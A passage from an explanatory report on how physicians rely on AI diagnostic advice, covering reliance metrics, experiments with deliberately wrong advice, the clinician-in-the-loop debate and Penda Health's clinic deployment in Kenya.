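For Dr. E, that is (84% + 90% + 90% − 100%) ÷ 2 = 82%, or 820 of the 1,000 cases. Concordance was 90%, so Dr. E followed wrong advice in 90% − 82% = 8% of cases. The tool was also right in 90% of cases, so Dr. E rejected right advice in another 8%. In the remaining 2%, Dr. E rejected wrong advice.

These four figures are enough to distinguish Dr. D from Dr. E. They can't show how many of Dr. E's 820 good decisions were influenced by the tool, and they don't give RAIR or RSR.

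### How a first decision can change the second

Asking for a first decision may affect what the physician does next. People tend to stick with an answer they have already given, which psychologists call anchoring, and reopening a finished case also takes effort.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eight of them recorded provisional answers before seeing the AI's. They then changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, which was 5% of the answers that had differed from the AI's, although the AI was more accurate than they were.

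The other 11 radiologists saw the AI's answers from the start. They reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% in the group that answered before seeing them. On the findings that experts agree about most easily, the radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start were slightly more accurate when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and slightly less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). The groups were small, and these differences in accuracy could be due to chance. Still, they suggest that recording a first decision makes physicians less likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. If so, RAIR measured this way will be lower than in ordinary use, and RSR will be higher.

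*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning, found a similar disadvantage to consulting the AI second. Clinicians who did so scored 82% overall, compared with 85% for those who consulted it first, but that difference could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did 8.9% better, which is less likely to be due to chance.

Leaving a gap between the two decisions might weaken the anchor, unless the physician gets a reminder. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reread mammograms with AI after four weeks but could see their own first scores, so the researchers describe the setting as "anchored". A long gap also creates a problem, because people's answers drift even without advice. A department shouldn't compare RAIR or RSR between physicians who gave their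 first decisions under different arrangements.

### A worked example: diagnosing ear disease

The published counts from a recent experiment show how much can go wrong when calculating reliance from a table of results. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) showed 100 eardrum images to 3 professors, 5 senior residents and 5 junior residents in Seoul. The doctors diagnosed each image as chronic infection, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later they diagnosed the same images again with the AI's answer shown. Two ear specialists had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

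| | Assessments |
|---|---|
| Total (13 doctors × 100 images) | 1,300 |
| First diagnosis differed from the AI's | 499 |
| Doctor then accepted the AI's diagnosis | 395, of which 379 were right |
| Doctor then rejected the AI's diagnosis | 104, of which 33 ended up right |
| Wrong at first, right in the end | 384 |
| Right at first, wrong in the end | 46 |

The switch fraction, taken directly from the table, is 395/499, or 79%. With the remaining published counts, accuracy works out to 64% initially and 90% at the end, a net gain of 338 correct answers.

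RAIR and RSR can't be read directly from the table, although several ratios look like them. The doctors were wrong at first in 467 assessments and corrected 384 of those (82%), but this isn't RAIR, because the AI was also wrong in some of the 467. The ratio 33/104 (32%) isn't RSR, because most of the 104 rejections came from doctors whose first diagnosis was wrong, so they had no right answer to keep.

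Both measures can be calculated to within a narrow range. The AI was right on 95 of the 100 images, so its advice was right in 1,235 assessments and wrong in 65.

- **RSR.** Of the 33 right answers after a rejection, most came from doctors who kept a right first diagnosis. Up to 5 may have come from doctors who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the right one without the AI's help, since the doctors corrected 384 errors but only 379 by accepting advice. That leaves 28 to 33 doctors' answers that survived wrong advice. Yi and colleagues report that another 13 right answers were lost after an initial disagreement with the AI. RSR is therefore between 28/41 and 33/46, or 68% to 72%.
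- **RAIR.** The doctors were right at first in 833 assessments. In 41 to 46 of these the AI was wrong, so both were right in 787 to 792. The AI was right 1,235 times in all, which leaves 443 to 448 assessments where it was right and the doctor was wrong. The doctors accepted its advice in 379 of them, so RAIR is about 85%.

The RSR is much less certain than the range of 68% to 72% suggests, because all the wrong advice concerned the same five images. Five different images might have given a very different RSR.

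In 33 of the 46 lost answers, the AI had agreed with the doctor's correct first diagnosis, but the doctor then chose a wrong one. Yi and colleagues think this probably reflects ordinary variation over three months. At most 13 of the losses could be cases of the AI misleading a doctor, and a few of those may also reflect ordinary variation. The 104 rejections cover only cases where the AI and the doctor initially disagreed. With the 33 cases where they had agreed, the doctors departed from the displayed advice at least 137 times.

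Drift and practice could also account for some of the corrections. All the doctors did the unaided reading first, so the experiment can't separate the AI's effect from whatever they learned in the meantime.

The doctors rejected correct advice and stayed wrong in 64 to 69 assessments, and they lost a right answer by accepting wrong advice in 13. Accepting all the advice would have given 95% accuracy instead of 90%. With an AI that made more mistakes, accepting bad advice could easily have led to more errors than rejecting good advice.

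### Does a fall in overrides mean improvement?

Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* that their framework reduced clinicians' override rate from 87.64% to 33.29%. If the override rate is the share of diagnoses that physicians rejected, that sounds like a big success.

Yu and colleagues had a language model produce diagnoses from the old records of 6,689 heart patients in Boston. A formula then scored each diagnosis on the model's stated confidence, the diagnosis's similarity to the one in the record, and the length of the text. The researchers counted an override whenever the score fell below a threshold, although no clinician had accepted or rejected anything. The override rate fell as they repeatedly adjusted the settings.

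The formula can accept a diagnosis that barely resembles the one in the record. When the model rates its own explanation as highly transparent, confidence gets a weight of 0.5, similarity 0.3 and length 0.2, and the threshold is 0.55. A diagnosis with a confidence score of 0.7, a suitable length and a similarity of 0.1 (the lowest the formula allows) scores 0.35 + 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.58 and passes.

In the study, the formula overrode 99.3% of low-confidence diagnoses and only 1.7% of high-confidence ones. Confidence was the largest part of the score in most cases, so this difference isn't evidence that confidence scores persuade clinicians. The formula couldn't be used at the bedside in this form because calculating similarity requires the recorded diagnosis. Yu and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and plan to compare its results with physicians' real override rates.

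Even a real fall in the override rate from 87.64% to 33.29% wouldn't be enough to show that physicians' reliance had improved. The same kinds of physicians would have to be seeing similar cases before and after, and independent reviewers would have to judge which recommendations were right. Above all, most of the additional recommendations that physicians accepted would have to be right. If half the tool's diagnoses were wrong, physicians who overrode only a third of all its diagnoses would accept a wrong one in at least a sixth of cases, and the higher override rate might have been safer.

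### Why comparisons between physicians mislead

Override rates depend heavily on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose two physicians each reject 70% of wrong advice and 5% of right advice. The one whose tool is right 95% of the time will override about 8% of its recommendations, while the one whose tool is right 80% of the time will override 18%. A similar gap can appear with a single tool if it is more accurate for one ward's patients than another's.

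Case mix also affects RAIR and RSR, even though both measures take account of whether the advice was correct. Some of a tool's errors are obvious to anyone who examines the patient, and others are nearly undetectable, so a physician who happens to get the obvious ones will have a better RSR. RAIR can be unfair to good physicians, because they make fewer mistakes and the ones they do make tend to be on difficult cases, where even correct advice may not look convincing.

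In the ear study, when their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, the professors accepted its advice 66% of the time and the junior residents 80%. The professors had less reason to switch, because the AI was right in only about 81% of its disagreements with them, compared with over 90% of those with junior residents. By the same arithmetic as before, the professors kept their right diagnosis in 11 of the 12 or 13 cases where the AI was wrong, while the junior residents did so in only 40% to 57%. The professors' RAIR was a little lower, at 77% to 79% against 82% or 83%. So they were somewhat less likely to accept good advice and probably much better at resisting bad advice, although the numbers of cases are tiny.

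Repeated alerts can make one decision look like many. If a physician follows an alert once for each of 19 patients and dismisses it 20 times for one other patient during a long admission, the override rate is 51% by alert but 5% by patient. Counting one decision per patient per episode is usually fairer, with a new episode starting when the patient's condition or the advice changes.

Small numbers of cases are the hardest problem to fix. If a physician resisted 8 of 12 wrong recommendations, the RSR would be 67%, but the exact 95% confidence interval, a standard range for how far chance could have moved the result, would run from about 35% to 90%. A colleague who resisted 11 of 12 would have an interval of about 62% to nearly 100%. These intervals overlap too much for the department to say who was better. If 40 physicians all had a true rate of two-thirds and 12 cases each, two or three of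 them would resist 5 or fewer by chance alone. These calculations treat each case as independent, so repeated alerts or a shared set of images make the uncertainty even greater.

To narrow the interval to about 10 percentage points either way, a department would need around 85 cases per physician in which the first decision was right and the advice was wrong. Such cases made up about 3% of assessments in the ear study, and at that rate each physician would have to record roughly 2,500 first decisions. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians made 736 decisions, but only 48 were such cases, about one per physician. Schemmer and colleagues avoided the shortage by choosing hotel reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. A hospital could select simulated cases this way, but not patients.

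Differences in how often physicians correct their mistakes need the same caution. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), individual doctors with AI help corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their wrong first diagnoses. If five equally good doctors each had 100 wrong first diagnoses, the highest and lowest correction rates would typically differ by about 11 percentage points through luck alone.

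Pooling physicians' results gives a more reliable number but can hide an individual who behaves differently. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* involved five cardiologists who read heart scans with and without AI advice. One left many real cases unreported (low sensitivity), and the AI's advice didn't change this. Among the other four, the score for distinguishing patients with the disease from those without it rose from 0.866 to 0.894 with AI advice, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers separated out the fifth cardiologist only after seeing the results, so the improvement among the rest is tentative. A peer reviewer would be more interested in the fifth cardiologist, and would have reason to read that person's cases before drawing any conclusion.

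### What review time can add

If the log records when the physician opened the advice and when they responded, a department can also calculate the time between the two. This time is most informative when it is too short for the task. A physician who accepts a five-paragraph treatment plan after two seconds can't have read it. The physician in the earlier head-injury case had a one-line banner open for 12 seconds, which was plenty of time to read it, but a reviewer can't tell from that whether the physician thought of blood thinners.

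A short recorded time doesn't necessarily mean the physician was careless. In the ear study, the median time per image was 3 seconds both with and without the AI, even though accuracy was very different between the two. An expert may recognise a condition at a glance, and a physician may have reached a decision before opening the advice.

Long times are also hard to interpret, because the log doesn't show whether the physician was thinking or answering the phone. Fogliato and colleagues dropped about 3% of their observations because the radiologist had spent over 15 minutes on an image, which they assumed meant a break. In the remaining data, the fastest radiologist averaged just over a minute per image and the slowest over six, so a single minimum time for everyone would mostly pick out people who work quickly.

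It makes more sense to compare a physician's review times with their own usual times on similar cases. If someone normally spends 40 seconds on a recommendation but accepts a run of them in 3 seconds each at the end of a night shift, a reviewer has good reason to read those cases. The times alone can't show whether any of the decisions were wrong.

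## How often do physicians follow wrong advice or reject right advice in experiments?

The rates at which physicians follow wrong advice or reject right advice vary widely, and they seem to depend heavily on how a tool presents its advice. In one experiment, radiologists' diagnoses matched a language model's wrong ones between 25% and 80% of the time, depending on the format. Experiments can measure these rates more directly than hospital records because researchers know the right answer in advance, can ask for a first decision in every case, and can make the advice wrong as often as they need.

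### Why citations both help and harm

Chanda and colleagues tested a language model that answers dermatology questions and shows the guideline and textbook passages behind each answer. Each of the 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw the model's answer, judged whether each passage supported it, and gave a final answer. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

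Physicians who started out wrong adopted right advice 64.3% of the time (RAIR), and those who started out right resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time (RSR). Because the model was usually right, under-reliance still led to more wrong answers than over-reliance did. Physicians stuck with a wrong answer despite right advice in 61 of 171 cases, and gave up a right answer after wrong advice in 17 of 48.

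Both rates depended heavily on whether the physician thought at least one passage supported the model's answer.

| | Physician saw support in a passage | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice after a wrong first answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice (RSR) | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians don't know whether the model is right, so they use the passages as a clue, which on average is a good one. Three physicians rated the passages for each of 192 questions. The model was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of them saw support, and on 65.8% of the rest. But a passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without answering the question. Suppose a tool recommends a drug for a pregnant patient and cites a real guideline that recommends it for adults in general. The guideline doesn't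 show that the drug is safe in pregnancy. If a physician had correctly decided against the drug but misses this gap, the citation will look like evidence that they were wrong.

Resistance fell from 92% to 35%, but the lower figure comes from only 23 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 53%. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing the model's answer. Those already inclined to accept the answer may have rated its sources more generously, in which case the citations didn't cause all of the deference. Every physician saw citations, so the experiment can't show how they would have responded to the same answers without citations.

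### One recommendation or several

Physicians treating sepsis have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 228 US critical care physicians each received four to six difficult written cases, with 14 to 16 possible treatment plans per case. Five specialists rated every plan without seeing the AI's advice. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to receive one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without advice.

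| Advice | Decisions that were optimal | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who got one recommendation did significantly better than those who were told which options to avoid. The other differences between groups could be due to chance, including the apparent advantage of one recommendation over no advice.

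The advice was poor partly because the researchers had deliberately chosen hard cases. They had also tested the system on the records of 6,928 past patients, and estimated that its recommendations were better overall than the treatments the original clinicians chose. They found no such advantage for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, or for those whose plausible treatments differed widely. A tool's overall accuracy can therefore mislead a reviewer looking at a difficult case.

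Physicians given one recommendation did much better than the recommendation, largely by adjusting it. Sivaraman and colleagues arranged the plans on a grid of fluids against vasopressors and measured how often physicians chose a plan one step away from the recommended one. When the recommendation was good, physicians who saw it chose such a plan 21.3% of the time, compared with 48.7% for unaided physicians. When it was poor, the share rose to 38.8% from 25.5% among unaided physicians, although that rise alone could be due to chance. Physicians tended to keep the AI's fluid plan and change the vasopressors.

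Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation". A log with only two categories would probably record it as an override, even though the advice may have shaped the decision. Some physicians also over-relied on the advice, choosing the exact recommended plan more often than unaided physicians did (26.8% against 8.0%). This increase was not clearly smaller when the recommendation was poor.

The reason a single recommendation worked best is less clear. Seven physicians wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient, including five in the single-recommendation group. Some of those given several options found the conflicting suggestions frustrating. These comments fit the idea that a simple recommendation leaves physicians more attention for the patient, but they come from very few people.

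An experiment in radiology also found problems with offering several possible diagnoses. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and one or two scans. One group got no advice. The others got GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

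Compared with no advice, accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher with step-by-step reasoning, 5.0 points higher with the single diagnosis and 2.5 points higher with the list. Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's. Where the table gives a range, the rate differed according to whether the explanation was correct.

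| Format | Matched a right diagnosis | Matched a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list (top entry) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues think step-by-step reasoning gives physicians something to check, while a list of five diagnoses makes it seem that the answer must be among them. The top entry was wrong in 7 of the 20 cases, and in 3 of those the right diagnosis was further down the list.

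The formats also changed GPT-4's answers, which makes the comparison less fair. GPT-4 was right in 16 cases with step-by-step reasoning, 15 with the single diagnosis and 13 with the top entry of the list, so the three groups saw different wrong diagnoses. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, accuracy was 96% with the list and 94% with step-by-step reasoning, so step-by-step reasoning no longer had an advantage. That analysis leaves out the cases where the format could have made the most difference, but it is a good reason not to conclude that step-by-step explanations protect physicians from wrong advice. The radiologists also gave no diagnosis before seeing GPT-4's, so some may have reached the same wrong diagnosis without it.

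### Deliberately wrong advice

The most alarming figures come from a 2026 preprint on neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with conditions such as stroke and brain injury, which Hudes describes in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*. In the experiment, 225 physicians read cases with AI advice attached. When the researchers steered the advice towards a harmful choice, physicians made a harmful decision in 49.4% of the targeted decisions, compared with 2.0% when the advice wasn't steered towards harm. Only 2 of the 225 detected the manipulation.

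This compares bad advice with good advice, so part of the gap may come from good advice preventing harmful decisions that physicians would have made on their own. Detecting manipulation is also harder than rejecting a bad recommendation. Physicians avoided the harmful choice about half the time, nearly always without realising that anyone had tampered with the advice.

Experience partly protects physicians from being misled by wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3%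 and 45.5% correctly.

Physicians trained to evaluate AI output can also be misled by it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians, all of whom had taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the group whose recommendations had no deliberate errors. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

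These averages understate the effect of wrong advice because they include the three cases that the researchers did not alter. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the gap in first-choice diagnoses on the altered cases was about 29 percentage points, twice the overall gap. The averages also include physicians who never looked at the advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

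The trial had no untrained group, so it couldn't show whether, or how much, AI training reduced automation bias. Sam Ashoo, a physician, was therefore wrong to write in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (2026) that the trial found training made no difference. But the trained physicians still made many more mistakes when the advice was wrong, so a department shouldn't treat a course certificate as evidence that a physician relies on AI appropriately.

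The same team then tested a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. Those who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

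The physicians got both cues together, so it isn't clear which one helped. The traffic light may have worked by showing them which recommendations were wrong rather than by making them more careful. It is effectively a second piece of AI advice, and a hospital that used one would need to log its colour alongside the recommendation. Otherwise a reviewer couldn't tell whether the light was red or green when a physician accepted bad advice.

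### Do physicians learn from outcomes?

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments with a total of 223 physicians to test whether physicians notice from their patients' outcomes that an AI tool is unreliable. In the first, 105 physicians saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time, and decided whether to give each an experimental drug. An AI label described half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were false, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw each patient's outcome immediately after deciding.

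They gave the drug to 89% of the patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive and 56% of those it had labelled less sensitive. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups. Their average rating was close to correct for the less sensitive group, at 51, but too high for the highly sensitive group, at 69.5.

The physicians' choices probably contributed to this. On average, they left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, compared with about 13 of the others. With so few untreated patients, it's hard to tell how many patients would have recovered without the drug, so it's easy to credit the drug with every recovery. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect in either group, but the physicians still didn't realise this.

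The label was the only thing the physicians knew about each patient, so it was reasonable to start by trusting it. In practice, they would also have a history and an examination. The problem may also have little to do with AI, since the same researchers had earlier found a similar pattern among members of the public without describing the labels as AI-based.

The result still matters for peer review, because a physician who nearly always follows a tool rarely sees what happens when its advice isn't followed. That physician's impression that the tool works well for their patients is therefore weak evidence, even after years of use. Department-wide figures that include cases where physicians departed from the advice are more informative, though the patients in those cases may have differed from the others in other ways.

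### Is a clinician in the loop a real safeguard?

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output before anyone acts on it, an arrangement often called "clinician in the loop". David Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in *Clinician in the loop* (2026) that patients can't rely on it as a failsafe. They describe an endocrinologist who judges a cyst on a thyroid scan to be harmless, while the AI flags it as probable cancer. If the endocrinologist accepts the AI's view, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the endocrinologist overrides it, they have to document the reasons, reassure the patient and risk liability if the AI turns out to be right. A busy clinician therefore has reasons to go along with the AI whether or not it is right.

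Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins, makes a similar argument in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). Doctors are supposed to rely on AI to make fewer mistakes, but they are also responsible for knowing when not to rely on it, which Myers calls an "almost superhuman" burden. Ashoo adds that properly checking an AI's synthesis of several studies can take as much work as answering the question from scratch. Ashoo also cites a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians detected 15.8% of the false statements in medical text written by GPT-4o, and did no better when the stakes were higher.

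The main counterargument is that physicians often do better with AI than without it. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, 37 of the 46 physicians improved and one got worse. In Yi and colleagues' ear study, doctors also changed wrong answers to right ones much more often than the reverse. In the randomised part of *First, do NOHARM* (2025), 101 attending physicians gave 606 responses to clinical cases, and AI assistance reduced the harm in generalists' responses.

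AI help doesn't always improve results, though. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 physicians with and without GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. It also reports that GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Later trials have been more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests the benefits may be larger when physicians have had AI training or when the tool is part of a collaborative workflow.

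Higher average accuracy doesn't answer the critics, because a failsafe matters only when the AI is wrong. In the counts that Chanda and colleagues published, the model was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians ended up right in 31 of those, or about a third. In another 44, the physicians had been wrong from the start. So they missed most of the model's mistakes, even though their overall accuracy rose by 12 percentage points.

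They also ended up wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions where the model was right. Always accepting the model's answer would have given 87.5% accuracy instead of 82.6%. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus (a change in the lining of the food pipe that can lead to cancer), examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong in 16% of cases. They changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one after a correct suggestion in only about 8%.

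The critics are therefore right that a hospital shouldn't count on the physician to catch the AI's mistakes. That alone doesn't justify withdrawing the tool or removing the physician from the decision. In a multiple-choice question, the physician and the model have the same facts, but at the bedside the physician can examine the patient and ask about medication, and may learn something that wasn't entered into the tool.

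### From written cases to real patients

Written cases, or vignettes, are better for comparing ways of presenting advice than for predicting how often physicians will follow wrong advice in practice. If researchers randomly assign physicians to two formats and give both groups the same cases and the same underlying advice, a difference in results is good evidence that the format matters. The rates themselves depend on the researchers' choices, especially how often the advice was wrong. In the two Pakistani trials, it was wrong in half of all cases, and a hospital would soon stop using a tool with that error rate.

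If a hospital's tool is wrong 2% of the time and physicians follow half of its wrong advice, over-reliance would affect 1% of decisions. But physicians may follow a different share of wrong advice in practice than in experiments. They might check less carefully when mistakes are rare, and a tool's natural mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than those planted by researchers. Several of these experiments also used models that are now well behind the best, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but physicians won't necessarily catch a larger share of those that remain.

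Participants also know that no patient will be affected. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* acknowledges that this may have changed how much its physicians relied on the advice. They could be careless, or they could be unusually suspicious because they know someone is studying their decisions.

Vignettes also usually leave out other people. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated unit and gave them some unsafe recommendations. Most promptly rejected the unsafe advice, and many asked for a senior colleague's help, which an online questionnaire doesn't allow. An experimenter playing the bedside nurse also persuaded a few physicians to accept the unsafe advice. A reviewer of a real case should therefore find out who else took part in the decision. Physicians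 may also copy AI advice less often in practice than the experiments suggest. One live trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no detectable sign in physicians' notes that they had adopted the chatbot's content directly.

The experimental results suggest which cases deserve a closer look, though they can't show that a particular physician over-relied on the advice on a particular day. The most useful cases to review are probably those where the physician changed a first decision after seeing the advice, especially if the advice came with a source. Suppose the physician treating the man with the headache had planned a CT scan, then cancelled it because the tool cited a guideline against scanning after minor head injuries. The reviewer should open the guideline and check whether it covers patients on blood thinners. The reviewer should also read what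 the physician typed into the tool, in case its advice only repeated the physician's own opinion.

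## What have comparisons in working clinics and hospitals found?

Comparisons in working clinics show that clinicians leave many AI warnings unresolved but can learn to act on more of them. Reviewers have found fewer errors in the notes of clinicians who use AI advice, but a large randomised trial in Kenya found no clear benefit to patients.

The most detailed evidence comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who aren't physicians but can diagnose and prescribe independently after three years of training and a one-year internship. Physicians might respond differently to the same advice, but a hospital could compare the advice with their decisions in the same way.

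### Penda's first version: advice on request

In February 2024, Penda added a button called AI Consult to its patient record. It sent the notes to a language model and returned advice. Its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians rated 31% of the answers, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. The logs contained the ratings but not the clinicians' decisions, so we can't tell from them whether anyone followed the advice.

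For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 of these visits, including the notes from before and after the advice. Clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice in 62% of visits. The advice was potentially harmful in 115 visits, and clinicians adopted it fully in 25 of those and partly in 42. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

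The reviewers had safety concerns about the clinician's first notes in 547 visits, but found that the advice had reduced the risk in only 118. The main reason was probably that clinicians ignored much of the useful advice, since the advice addressed most or all of the clinical issues in 97% of visits. However, they did act on more than half of the harmful advice.

Penda's own audit of 100 visits had found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of the advice was harmful, as the larger review found, an audit of that size would almost certainly have found some. The two groups of reviewers probably had different standards for what counts as harmful, or looked at different kinds of visits.

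### The second version: green, yellow and red

The version that Penda introduced in January 2025 automatically checks the notes each time the clinician finishes with one of five fields: the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Penda had first tried checking only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

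Each check returns one of three colours:

- **Green** means no concerns, and appears as a tick.
- **Yellow** means moderate concerns. A bell appears, and the clinician can choose whether to open the advice.
- **Red** means a serious safety concern. The clinician must acknowledge a pop-up before continuing, but doesn't have to change anything.

Suppose a clinician prescribes an antibiotic for a child with a cold, and the tool returns red. If the clinician removes the antibiotic, the tool checks again and probably returns green. A change from red on the first call to green on the last suggests that the clinician acted on the warning. If the clinician keeps the antibiotic, the last call is still red, and Penda counts the visit as "left in red".

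A visit left in red doesn't necessarily involve a mistake. The clinician may not have seen the warning, may have dismissed it without reading it, or may have had a good reason to disagree. One clinician complained that the tool marked injections red even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. A change from red to green can also mislead, because a clinician may be able to clear some warnings by writing a fuller note without changing the patient's care.

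Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly chose about half the clinicians at each clinic to see the tool's output. For the others, the tool ran in "shadow mode", which logged the colours without showing them. Some reds disappear anyway as the clinician completes the notes, so Penda needed the shadow group to tell how many disappeared because of the warning.

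| Share of visits | With the tool, at the start | With the tool, at the end | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| First call red | 45% | 35% | 45–50% throughout |
| Last call red | 35–40% | 20% | 35–40% at the start, 40% later |

At the start, clinicians who could see the warnings left about as many visits in red as those who couldn't. By the end, they left half as many. The share of visits that started in red also fell, so clinicians were avoiding some problems before the tool flagged them. They may have been learning to treat patients better, or learning to write notes the tool wouldn't flag.

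### What changed after coaching

In the first month, Penda's engineers fixed delays that had made warnings arrive too late, bringing the average response time to under three seconds. From March, Penda also began active coaching. Respected colleagues at each clinic helped others use the tool, and managers told clinicians their left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their peers'. Many were surprised by their ranking. Coaches also asked clinicians to write notes during the visit, because some had been entering prescriptions after the patient had collected the medicine.

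The study can't show how much of the improvement came from coaching, since the warnings had also become faster and more reliable. Not all clinicians improved. Those with the lowest left-in-red rates went from about 20% to zero, but those with the highest rates got worse again towards the end. Korom and colleagues suspect that this second group had disengaged.

Ranking clinicians this way rewards them for agreeing with the tool, which is useful only if the tool is usually right. To check whether it was, Korom and colleagues asked physicians to look for errors in the notes.

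| Colour of the last call | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

Red treatment plans were twice as likely as green ones to contain an error, so the colour is a good way to choose cases for review. It is much less reliable for judging whether a particular plan is wrong, because reviewers found no treatment error in about a third of visits with a red plan and found one in about a third of visits with a green plan. For decisions about tests, error rates were about the same whatever the colour. A clinician who clears every red warning may be giving excellent care, or may be giving in to warnings that they have good reason to reject.

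### Did care improve?

The physicians reviewed notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. The study reports the relative reduction in errors and the number of visits needed to avoid one error, which together give the approximate error rates. With the tool, there was one fewer treatment error per 13.9 visits, a drop of 7.2 percentage points. The relative reduction was 12.7%, so the treatment error rate without the tool was about 7.2 ÷ 0.127 = 57%.

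| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7–18%) |

These figures cover the period after coaching began. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and could have been due to chance.

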